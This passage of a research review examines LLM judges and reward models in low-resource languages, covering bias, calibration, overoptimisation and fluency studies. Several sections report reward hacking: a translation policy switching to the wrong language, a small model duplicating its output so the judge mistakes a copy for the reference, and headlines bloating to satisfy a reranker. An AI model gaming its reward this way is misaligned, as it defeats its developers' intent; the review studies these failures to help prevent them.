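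Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the judge's internal representation of translated text is closer to its representation of English, and the second is that translated wording is easier to predict from an English version of the same text. Judges tended to choose the machine version when it was more predictable, which fits the lower scores for surprising chat answers in the previous study. The evidence for closeness to English is less clear, because the main analysis and the appendix report correlations in opposite directions. Both causes are plausible for models that learned mostly from English and then from translated examples, but the correlations don't prove either one.

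The researchers designed DIBJudge to remove the bias. During training, it creates two internal representations of the text and uses only one to reach a verdict. The other is trained to capture how close the text is to English and how predictable it is. A penalty discourages overlap between the two, so that signs of translationese end up in the one that doesn't affect the verdict. Another penalty limits how much information the first representation can carry, which should make it drop irrelevant details.

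The method seems to make better judges in general. An 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for a judge of the same size that Anugraha and colleagues had trained on the same data. In Swahili, DIBJudge's accuracy on MM-Eval was 81.5%, and the other judge's was 77.5%.

Zhang and colleagues report that DIBJudge reduces translationese bias most in low-resource languages, but in their results with added errors, the proportional reductions are smallest in those languages. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge cut the bias on Aya by 58% in high-resource languages and 38% in low-resource ones. On Belebele, a reading test, the reductions were 84% and 17%. If much of the problem in Yoruba is that the judge can't read the language well, separating out the signs of translation can help only partly.

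### Surface cues in questions about culture

A judge may also reward an answer for mentioning a culture, regardless of whether the answer is right about it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with its own test, CARB, which covers 10 cultures. Its 8,576 prompts are about everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, such as idioms. Judges pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and questions about values were the hardest.

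To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers edited 100 answers about each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). One edit changed the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. The others removed the name, translated the answer or reworded it. A judge that understands the culture should react strongly to the first edit and weakly to the rest. The best judges did, but the weaker ones reacted more to the surface changes.

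Some of those reactions may have been reasonable, because if a user asks a question in Arabic, an answer in another language is worse even when its facts are correct. For generative judges, the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, which can differ from the verdict it would have written.

CARB's results suggest that a judge with little knowledge of a culture will rely more on superficial signs. M-RewardBench would be unlikely to reveal this. When Zhang and colleagues trained a chat model with each of 17 reward models, CARB accuracy explained over 60% of the variation in the trained models' results on cultural tests, while M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10%. However, none of CARB's languages has very little data, so the test doesn't show how judges treat answers about, say, Yoruba customs.

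### Why implicit reward models depend on exact wording

How a judge calculates its reward can also affect its accuracy on new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared classifiers with implicit reward models, which calculate a reward from the probability of each token in the response. They trained both types from the same six small language models on the same English preference data. Classifiers were more often the more accurate type on paraphrased or translated test responses. When the researchers changed the subject to mathematics or programming instead of changing the wording, implicit reward models did as well or better.

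A classifier's reward depends on the model's internal representation of the whole response. If two responses have similar representations because they mean the same thing, training that raises the reward of one will usually raise the other's too. An implicit reward model, by contrast, has to make a response's exact tokens more probable to raise its reward. Learning to favour "see a doctor" may therefore do little for "consult a physician", and Razin and colleagues show that training on one response can even lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

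They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit reward model and a classifier to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. The implicit reward model was right on 99.3% of the test cases and the classifier on 98.0%, even though the implicit reward model couldn't produce any correct routes itself. So it can recognise a good answer without being able to write one.

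Translating a response from English into Hausa changes nearly all of its tokens, which could particularly disadvantage an implicit reward model trained on English preferences. But a classifier benefits only if it represents the English and Hausa texts similarly, which is less likely when it has seen little Hausa. Classifiers had no obvious advantage over implicit reward models on M-RewardBench.

### Can a judge tell when it is wrong?

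Weak judges would be less of a problem if they were confident only when right, because a developer could send the uncertain cases to a native speaker. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested whether a model's confidence could be used this way in 16 African languages. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions rather than judging other models' answers, so the evidence about judges is indirect.

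Grimbly measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages for seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

| Measure of confidence | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 54% | 71% |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 60% | 82% |

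In African languages, the models' stated confidence is barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. One reason could be that the questions are harder for the models in these languages, since confidence is also a poor guide on hard English questions. When Grimbly kept just enough of the hardest English questions to match the models' accuracy in African languages, the gap between English and African languages almost disappeared. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models still got more questions wrong in African languages. The results can't show whether the models are worse at judging their own answers in these languages, or whether their confidence is less reliable only because they find the questions harder.

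Deferring to people would be expensive because they would have to answer most of the questions. Suppose a developer wants a model to make no more errors in an African language than it makes in English, and lets it answer only when it is confident enough. If confidence is measured by the probability of each answer, the models could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. They could have answered 51% if their confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

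Adjusting the confidence figures doesn't solve this. Grimbly rescaled them separately for each model and language, which cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05. But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. Translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty.

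Across the models and languages that Grimbly tested, confidence became more informative as accuracy rose. The best current models are far more accurate in Yoruba than the ones in this test, so their confidence may be more informative there.

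## What does a weak judge do to the model trained on it?

A weak judge can slow training down or lead it in the wrong direction, depending on the mistakes it makes. Random mistakes mostly mean that a developer needs more labels to detect the same preference. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In one translation experiment, a model that used the wrong language 8% of the time did so 92% of the time after training.

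### How much data random mistakes cost

Suppose that native speakers would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a judge gives the same labels as they would, except that it flips a random fraction e of them. The judge marks A as better if speakers would choose A and it doesn't flip the label, which has probability p(1 − e), or if they would choose B and it does, which has probability (1 − p)e. Together:

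observed preference for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

They shrink the better answer's lead by a factor of 1 − 2e, but they don't reverse it as long as the judge is right more than half the time. If speakers prefer A 60% of the time, the labels look like this:

| Judge's accuracy (1 − e) | Labels in favour of A | Lead over 50% | Labels needed to detect the lead |
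|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 10 points | about 100 |
| 90% | 58% | 8 points | about 156 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 points | about 625 |
| 60% | 52% | 2 points | about 2,500 |

The last column gives the number of labels at which the lead is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. A judge with 70% accuracy therefore needs about four times as many labels as one with 90%, and a judge with 60% accuracy needs about 16 times as many. For close pairs like this one, the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2e)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.16 at 70% and 0.04 at 60%.

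At 50% accuracy the factor is zero, so adding more labels doesn't help. The two reward models that Ghosal and colleagues tested in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia averaged 52.7% accuracy. If their mistakes were random, training on their labels would take about 220 times as many pairs as training on labels from a judge with 90% accuracy.

Needing four times as many labels may be less of a problem than it sounds. A judge's labels are cheap, and each extra label adds less than the one before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for how much a policy can gain from preference training:

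gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. K is measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained policy gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and training on the labels can't move the policy toward anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best answer improves very slowly as the number of answers grows.

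Aouad and colleagues show that the rule keeps the same form when the labels are noisy. It also closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. By this rule, going from 10,000 to 40,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by only about 7%, so using a judge that is 70% accurate instead of 90% might reduce the gain only slightly. This estimate is rough because their noisy labels are mostly wrong on close pairs, while a weak judge of Yoruba might also get obvious ones wrong.

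The rule is also unlikely to hold for very small datasets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. A language with a few hundred human preference pairs would be far below that threshold, and random labelling errors would presumably raise the threshold further.

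### Why consistent mistakes get worse with training

More data doesn't help if a judge's errors are always in the same direction. If a judge gives longer Lao answers higher marks regardless of their content, ten times as many labels will only make the reward model favor longer answers more consistently.

Training also makes such errors matter more. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the more a developer trains the policy to score highly, the more overrated answers it will produce.

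Whether this only wastes effort or actually makes the policy worse depends on the errors. Gao and colleagues first consider a simple case in which a score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow a bell curve, then on average:

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the judge's errors vary as much as answer quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is really only one point better. A higher score still means a better answer, so training never makes the policy worse.

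Their experiments at OpenAI turned out differently. A large reward model took the place of human raters and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This pattern is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the large model's score:

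best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve quality at a given distance.

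The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the large model's preferences were the standard. The smaller models' errors came from learning those preferences imperfectly. A developer working in a low-resource language would also have to deal with the judge's own mistakes.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls in the same way with DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these results well, though a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

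To stop training when quality peaks, a developer needs a measure of quality independent of the judge. In English, they can ask people to rate a sample of answers every so often. A developer who has no Yoruba speakers to ask sees only the judge's score, which keeps rising after quality has started to fall.

### An accurate judge can still be a poor teacher

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, but a policy also needs clear differences between rewards to learn quickly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences by reward variance, which is how much the reward varies among the answers a policy is likely to write. If a reward model gives all of these answers almost the same reward, the policy has little to learn from, even if the tiny differences are in the right order. The paper proves that the minimum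 training time for a given improvement grows as the variance falls, doubling when the variance drops to an eighth of its original value.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, again with a strong reward model as the standard of quality. They trained some of the reward models on pairs of the policy's own answers, some on pairs from an existing dataset, and some on a mixture. They also built one that ranked every pair correctly but gave rewards very close together. These are four of them:

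| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, rewards close together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had deliberately made one of them accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation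 of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the policy's quality levels off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

Low variance is a plausible problem in low-resource languages. The Bashkir judges, for example, understated the difference between good and bad models. A reward model with the same weakness could be reasonably accurate on a test, yet the model trained on it could still improve slowly.

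In the table, the reward model trained on the dataset's answers was 76% accurate on that kind of answer but only 59% accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this weakness trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. If the mistakes were random, labels with 59% accuracy would carry about a ninth as much information as labels with 76% accuracy. M-RewardBench and similar tests also use answers from other models, so a judge may be less accurate in training than its score on them suggests.

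### When higher scores for a language cancel out

Judges often score the same answer higher in some languages than in others, but this doesn't necessarily affect training. Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

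Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge adds two points to every Ukrainian answer, the mean of a group of Ukrainian answers rises by two points and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. The extra points also cancel out when both answers in a preference pair are in the same language, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards.

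The judge's extra points for Ukrainian answers no longer cancel out if the policy can switch languages. Suppose a user asks a question in English and the policy writes three English answers with true qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and a Ukrainian answer with a quality of 2. If the judge adds two points to the Ukrainian answer, it gets a reward of 4 and the largest advantage in the group, although it is only average and the user may not be able to read it. Repeated over many prompts, this could teach the policy to answer in Ukrainian. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* raises this possibility but doesn't test it by training a policy. A judge that also marks down replies in the wrong language would counteract the effect.

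When a developer filters SFT data with one cut-off score for all languages, the extra points also let bad answers pass, and the model learns to imitate them.

Even when training uses a single language, GRPO cancels out a judge's error only if the error is the same for every answer. If a judge gives bad Hindi answers high scores because it misses their faults, good and bad answers end up with similar rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies the small differences that remain, including any that are due to chance.

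### A translation model that learned to use the wrong language

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show how far a policy can exploit a judge's blind spot. They used reinforcement learning on untranslated text alone to improve translation in languages with few human translations. Their judge was MetricX, a model that scores a translation against its source sentence on a scale from −25 to 0. Its scores agree well with human ratings of ordinary translations, but they barely depend on which language the translation is in. It gave a Korean translation a nearly perfect −2.4 when the requested language was Chinese, and it gives a perfect score to an output that just repeats the source sentence.

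They trained LLaMAX3-8B, an open translation model, with MetricX alone and then with additional checks:

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, a language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

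The human translations averaged 62 tokens. spBLEU measures how much an output overlaps with them. xCOMET is a quality rating from another model, set here to the lowest possible score for any output in the wrong language. Both scores are averages over many language pairs.

With MetricX alone as the reward, the policy almost stopped translating into the requested language. The language check fixed this by giving the lowest reward, −25, whenever a language identification program detected the wrong language. But spBLEU was still lower than before training, which the researchers attribute to translations that added content.

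The last addition, word alignment, uses a multilingual model to compare the words of the source and the translation. The reward falls if many words in either text have no counterpart in the other. With all three parts, spBLEU rose above its starting point. In a blind comparison with the original model, people preferred the new translations from English into Kannada 51% of the time and rated the two equal 39% of the time. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%.

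The xCOMET scores show why a developer shouldn't evaluate a policy only with a judge similar to the one used to train it. The model trained without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the final model, although its output overlapped much less with human translations. Liu and colleagues chose the weight of the word alignment score mainly by spBLEU, because they expected policies trained on one learned metric to get inflated scores on others.

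A policy can also find weaknesses that nobody would think to check. MetricX can take a human reference translation as an extra input after the translation it is rating. A model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation twice, so MetricX treated the second copy as the human reference. It did this in every case, though the larger models didn't.

One encouraging result is that two automatic checks were enough to make MetricX useful, even though it was just as weak in the successful run as in the failed one. But a program can detect the wrong language or missing words fairly easily. Detecting Yoruba that is grammatical but unnatural is much harder, so a policy that exploited MetricX by producing it might go unnoticed.

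Developers can also use a flawed judge more cautiously. Liu and colleagues used the full reward only to pick the best of 32 translations, then trained the model to imitate the selected translations. This improved spBLEU by about 70% as much as reinforcement learning did.

### Headlines that grew five times too long

A judge can also score one quality correctly and leave out the others. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with weak Thai to write Thai headlines for Chinese news. They had 10,000 examples of Thai headlines and 100,000 Chinese texts without Thai headlines. For the Chinese texts, a reranker, which is a search-engine model that estimates how well a document matches a query, provided the reward. It rewarded headlines for covering the source's content, so the trained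 model's headlines covered more and more of it.

The researchers tried several ways to control the length. An LLM judge marked the results on accuracy, fluency and conciseness:

| Reward | Average length in characters | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker and a check that the text is Thai | 867 | 1.70 |
| The same, with penalties for repetition and unusual length | 532 | 2.30 |
| Reranker with a length limit based on the source | 180 | 1.44 |

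The reference headlines averaged 162 characters. The length penalty applied only to answers more than 2.5 times the median length in their batch, so it couldn't stop all the answers from growing longer together. A stricter limit kept headlines short, but the policy then left out names and events. Switching to a variant of GRPO didn't help either, which suggests that the reward, not the algorithm, caused the problem.

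Su and colleagues therefore treated reinforcement learning as a middle step. They took the highest-scoring version and trained it again on the 10,000 Thai examples to restore the headline style. An LLM judge preferred the result to a model trained only with SFT in 72% of cases. Some of this advantage could come from the extra training on Thai examples, since the final model was trained on them for four passes and the SFT model for three. No Thai speakers rated the headlines. The final model also did better than the SFT model on 100 longer translations, especially at preserving facts.

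They also tried a different reward in Thai, the similarity between the source and the headline. It was less prone to reward length, but most of its scores fell between 55 and 70, and the final model was worse, as Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance would predict.

For Tibetan, which has no strong reranker, the researchers trained their own similarity model on Tibetan and Chinese captions. Policies trained with two versions of this reward had almost the same overlap with the reference captions. But the comparison doesn't include a model without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the reward improved the Tibetan.

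### Does preference training need supervised training first?

Preference training may also fail because the policy doesn't know the language well enough to benefit. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained models to teach ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, to English speakers. They started from dictionaries that native speakers had checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the entries to write lessons for SFT and the preferred answer in each preference pair, and small open models wrote the rejected one. No judge compared the answers, so the labels relied on Gemini's answer always being better.

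The table shows overlap with reference answers, measured by a version of ChrF:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| DPO only | 25.9 | 28.1 |
| SFT only | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.0 | 35.9 |

DPO improved both models without SFT (by 0.4 and 1.3 points), but it added more after SFT (1.5 and 1.9 points), and SFT alone helped much more than DPO alone. Belay and colleagues conclude that SFT is a prerequisite for useful preference training in these languages, which is a little too strong given the gains without it.

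The researchers explain that DPO teaches preferences and not knowledge of the language. A similar limit applies to reinforcement learning, where the policy learns only from its own answers. If it produces a good Yoruba answer once in 10,000 attempts, groups of eight answers will almost never include a good one for the judge to reward.

These results are only indirect evidence about chat in African languages, because the lessons are mostly in English. The preference pairs may also have taught the models to write like Gemini, which would raise their overlap with reference answers that resemble Gemini's. When GPT-5.2 marked the trained models for teaching quality and accuracy, it gave Llama 70% and Gemma 66%, although Gemma's overlap was higher. It isn't clear which measure is the better guide.

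### Safety training in low-resource languages

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often with the same methods and judges as other preference training. In an early test, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, compared its effects in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. (They followed the classification used for NLLB, the translation model.) They translated an English safety dataset into all ten languages and used it to train Llama 2 7B, first with SFT and then with RLHF. The table shows how often the models complied when they gave a relevant answer to a harmful request:

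| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After SFT and RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

SFT reduced the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by 10 in low-resource ones. (The paper states somewhat different reductions, which don't match its before-and-after figures.) RLHF then undid part of the improvement, leaving the rate in low-resource languages almost as high as before SFT.

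The reward model was 63.3% accurate in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues see this as a reason RLHF failed, and it could explain why RLHF didn't help in Hausa or Igbo. But RLHF raised the share of harmful responses by about the same amount in both groups, 9 points in high-resource languages and 7 in low-resource ones. If the reward model's guessing were the main problem, the damage should have been greater in the low-resource languages. Something else, such as the training settings or a reward model that was too weak even in English or Spanish, may have caused the harm in both groups.

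The figures are also uncertain. The models often gave irrelevant answers, and excluding these from the calculation of the harmful share left only about a quarter of the answers in low-resource languages. A translation model produced the training data and translated the answers back into English for GPT-4 to classify. Poor translation could therefore have weakened the training or distorted the results, which no native speakers checked.

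Llama 2 is very old, but more recent work suggests safety judges are still weak in some languages. In Ghosal and colleagues' 2025 tests, open reward models averaged about 52% on safety pairs in four Indian languages. Skywork's reward model is more lenient in Ukrainian than in English, so a developer who used it with a single cut-off to choose safety examples would train a model to be less cautious in Ukrainian.

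Azime and colleagues say most AI safety research focuses on English. They are still working out which African languages have enough resources for a safety benchmark. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and they consider only 58 for anything above their lowest category of readiness. Without such a benchmark, a developer who trained a model on safety data in one of the other languages would have no standard way to check whether the training worked.

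### Is the judge to blame, or a lack of pretraining?

Shen and colleagues argue that the root cause of their results is a shortage of pretraining text. The best evidence for this is that SFT also worked only half as well in low-resource languages. SFT used example answers and no reward model, so a weak judge can't have caused the difference. Training on data from a single low-resource language didn't help that language either.

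They also tested the idea directly with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with more pretraining in other languages. After the same SFT, ALMA gave harmful answers in 68.2% of low-resource cases, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2. They take the drop as support for the idea, but the harmful share in high-resource languages fell by the same 2.4 points, so the gap between the groups didn't shrink. The extra pretraining may have been too limited to narrow it. Poor translation of the training data would also explain why SFT worked less well.

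The translation experiments by Liu and colleagues allow a better comparison, because they trained three models with the same reward. These are the spBLEU scores for translation into Swahili, averaged over many source languages:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| TranslateGemma 4B | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| LLaMAX3-8B | 13.2 | 17.2 |

The model that already translated best into Swahili gained the most, and Qwen3-8B was still almost useless after training. All three were trained with the same reward, so the differences in results must come from the models. The models differ in more than their knowledge of Swahili, but the pattern fits the view that preference training mainly builds on what a model can already do.

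The judge clearly caused some failures, though. LLaMAX3 translated into the requested language over 90% of the time before it was trained with MetricX, and less often afterward. The headline model could already write Thai headlines before training with the reranker made its output rambling. More pretraining in Swahili or Thai wouldn't have corrected either reward. So a lack of pretraining seems to limit how much a policy can gain, while a judge's consistent errors can make the policy worse than it was before training.

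The two causes often occur together, because having little text in a language leads to both weak policies and weak judges. The first problem should be smaller in newer models than in Llama 2, but Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 67% on seven tasks in African languages and 81% in English, while Gemma 3 27B averaged 53% and 80%. Researchers could separate the causes by training one policy with judges of different strengths in a language the policy already handles well, such as Norwegian.

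## Can a model become more fluent than its judge?

A model can become more fluent than its judge, at least in Norwegian. Researchers at the University of Oslo trained a chat model with a judge that writes clumsy Norwegian, and native speakers preferred the trained model's Norwegian to the judge's in about nine out of ten comparisons. The model could write fluent Norwegian before the judge scored anything, and the training method preserved this ability. In languages with much less text than Norwegian, there may be no fluent model to start from.

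### Three stages of training

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, wanted to build a chat model for Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, without any Norwegian example answers. They define fluent text as text that reads as though a native speaker wrote it, whether or not it is accurate. The training had three stages:

1. Pretraining on Norwegian. They started from NorMistral-11B, a version of the mostly English model Mistral Nemo with a lot of further pretraining on Norwegian and related languages.
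2. A short SFT in English. The model went once through 1,000 English conversations, to learn to answer questions instead of continuing a text. The researchers kept this stage short so that it wouldn't forget its Norwegian.
3. On-policy training in Norwegian. At each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 128 Norwegian prompts. A judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the policy learned from the scores.

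The prompts were machine-translated from No Robots, an English dataset of prompts with human-written answers. The policy never trained on a translated answer. The judge was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, which has the same origin as the policy but not its extra Norwegian pretraining. The researchers chose this judge to rule out the possibility that the policy got its fluency from the judge.

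The policy learns from the same advantage as in GRPO, so a score matters only relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the eight answers score 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the answer with a 9 has an advantage of about 2 and becomes more likely. The answer with a 4 becomes less likely, and the answers with a 6 have no effect.

A penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text that the judge happens to like. Training maximises:

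average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

At each position in an answer, the KL divergence is:

sum over all possible next tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / p₀(token))

Here p is the token's probability under the policy and p₀ its probability under the starting model. The researchers set β to 0.01.

### What native speakers preferred

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with SFT on the No Robots answers, translated into Norwegian by Tower-Plus-72B, a strong open translation model. The on-policy model, the SFT model and the judge then each answered the same 100 prompts, written by native speakers. Five native speakers compared the three answers to each prompt in pairs, 300 pairs in all, for fluency alone, which took each of them 15 to 20 hours. In each pair, the answer that more of them preferred got one point, and a tie gave each answer half a point.

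The on-policy model won 67.5% of the points against the SFT model and 91.8% against its own judge. But the SFT model also won 87.5% against the judge, so most of the advantage over the judge seems to come from the Norwegian pretraining that both trained models share. The on-policy method added a smaller improvement.

About a third of the comparisons between the two trained models were ties, so the on-policy model must have won about half of all the comparisons and lost about a sixth. This difference is too large to be chance across 100 prompts, but the test covers only one trained model per method. The judge sometimes wrote in Danish, and the annotators had to mark down any answer partly in another language, so some of the judge's losses may not reflect clumsy Norwegian.

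### Eight judges, one level of fluency

Samuel and colleagues trained a classifier to score Norwegian fluency so they could test more judges without hiring people each time. They trained it on language learners' sentences paired with corrected versions, and on native sentences paired with versions translated into English and back. When the native speakers preferred one answer in a pair, the classifier matched their preference 85.5% of the time, while individual annotators matched the group's preference 83.2% of the time. The classifier is built on NorMistral, so it might favour policies that started from the same model, but it ranked the three models in the same order as the people did.

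The researchers repeated the training with eight judges. In the table, the reading score is accuracy on questions about Norwegian texts, and the writing score is how often an LLM judge preferred the model's Norwegian text to that of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Writing | Reading | Judge's fluency | Trained policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 70.4 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
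| Mixtral 8x22B | 20.2 | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 29.7 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.2 | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.9 | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43.5 | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |

The judges' fluency was almost uncorrelated with the policies' fluency (0.067). With only eight judges this correlation is imprecise, but the narrow range of the last column is convincing on its own. The policy trained with the least fluent judge scored within half a point of the one trained with the most fluent judge.

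Samuel and colleagues also see no clear relation between a policy's fluency and its judge's reading or writing scores, but in their figures the correlation between writing score and fluency is 0.77. This could easily be a coincidence, since there is one policy per judge and the policies differ by only two points. Still, a judge that writes better Norwegian might help a little.

### What translated data does to fluency

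SFT on translated answers lowered fluency because the model learned to imitate the translations. In one answer the SFT model placed Eurovision "på en natt i mai", a word-for-word translation of "on a night in May", although Norwegian doesn't use "på" there. The model's fluency score also depended heavily on the translator. It was 85.7 with translations from Tower-Plus, 75.5 with NLLB and 68.2 with a much smaller translation model. Translations into a language with less data would probably be worse.

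Even a little translated data did some harm. When the researchers translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian for the second stage and kept the later on-policy training the same, the final policy scored 91.0 instead of 94.2, which is lower than any policy in the table. Going through the English conversations four times instead of once gave 92.8, but this drop may be chance, because it is no larger than the variation between policies trained with different judges.

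Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, found a similar loss in Swedish by checking which of two sentences a model considers more probable. For "I enjoy drawing", for instance, a model can prefer the natural "Jag tycker om att rita" or the literal "Jag njuter av att rita". These are the percentages of pairs in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adapted to Scandinavian languages, preferred the better sentence before and after SFT on translated data:

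| What the better sentence avoids | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Learners' wrong word choices | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Altered idioms | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 |

Grammar hardly suffered, but the preference for natural wording over translationese fell most of the way to chance. The test had only 134 translationese pairs, and the number of correct choices fell from 110 to 80. In two much smaller models this preference fell to exactly 50%, and the decline began early in training. The model that translated their training data was told to sound as natural as possible, and a manual check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. A quick look at translated data may therefore miss what a model will learn from it.

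Kunz doesn't compare translated data with native Swedish data, so SFT itself may have caused part of the loss. The examples were formal and technical, and Kunz suspects they also pushed the models away from the conversational wording of many idioms. The Norwegian test with 1,000 conversations is better controlled because it compares the same examples in English and in translation.

Translated data can still be useful for other purposes. Models pretrained on *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of text translated into 36 languages, scored much higher on standard benchmarks in five European languages than models pretrained on native text. But these benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice. When an LLM judge compared the models' writing, it found differences in fluency between translation systems that the benchmark scores didn't show. A developer who looked only at those scores could make a model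 less fluent without noticing.

### Why a clumsy judge did so little harm

In on-policy training, the judge only affects which of the policy's own answers become more likely, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate the judge's writing. If the policy samples eight answers and all of them are in good Norwegian, it learns from good Norwegian whichever one the judge prefers.

A simplified model makes this more precise. Suppose that each training step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. The average fluency of the policy's answers to a prompt then changes in proportion to:

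correlation between score and fluency × standard deviation of fluency

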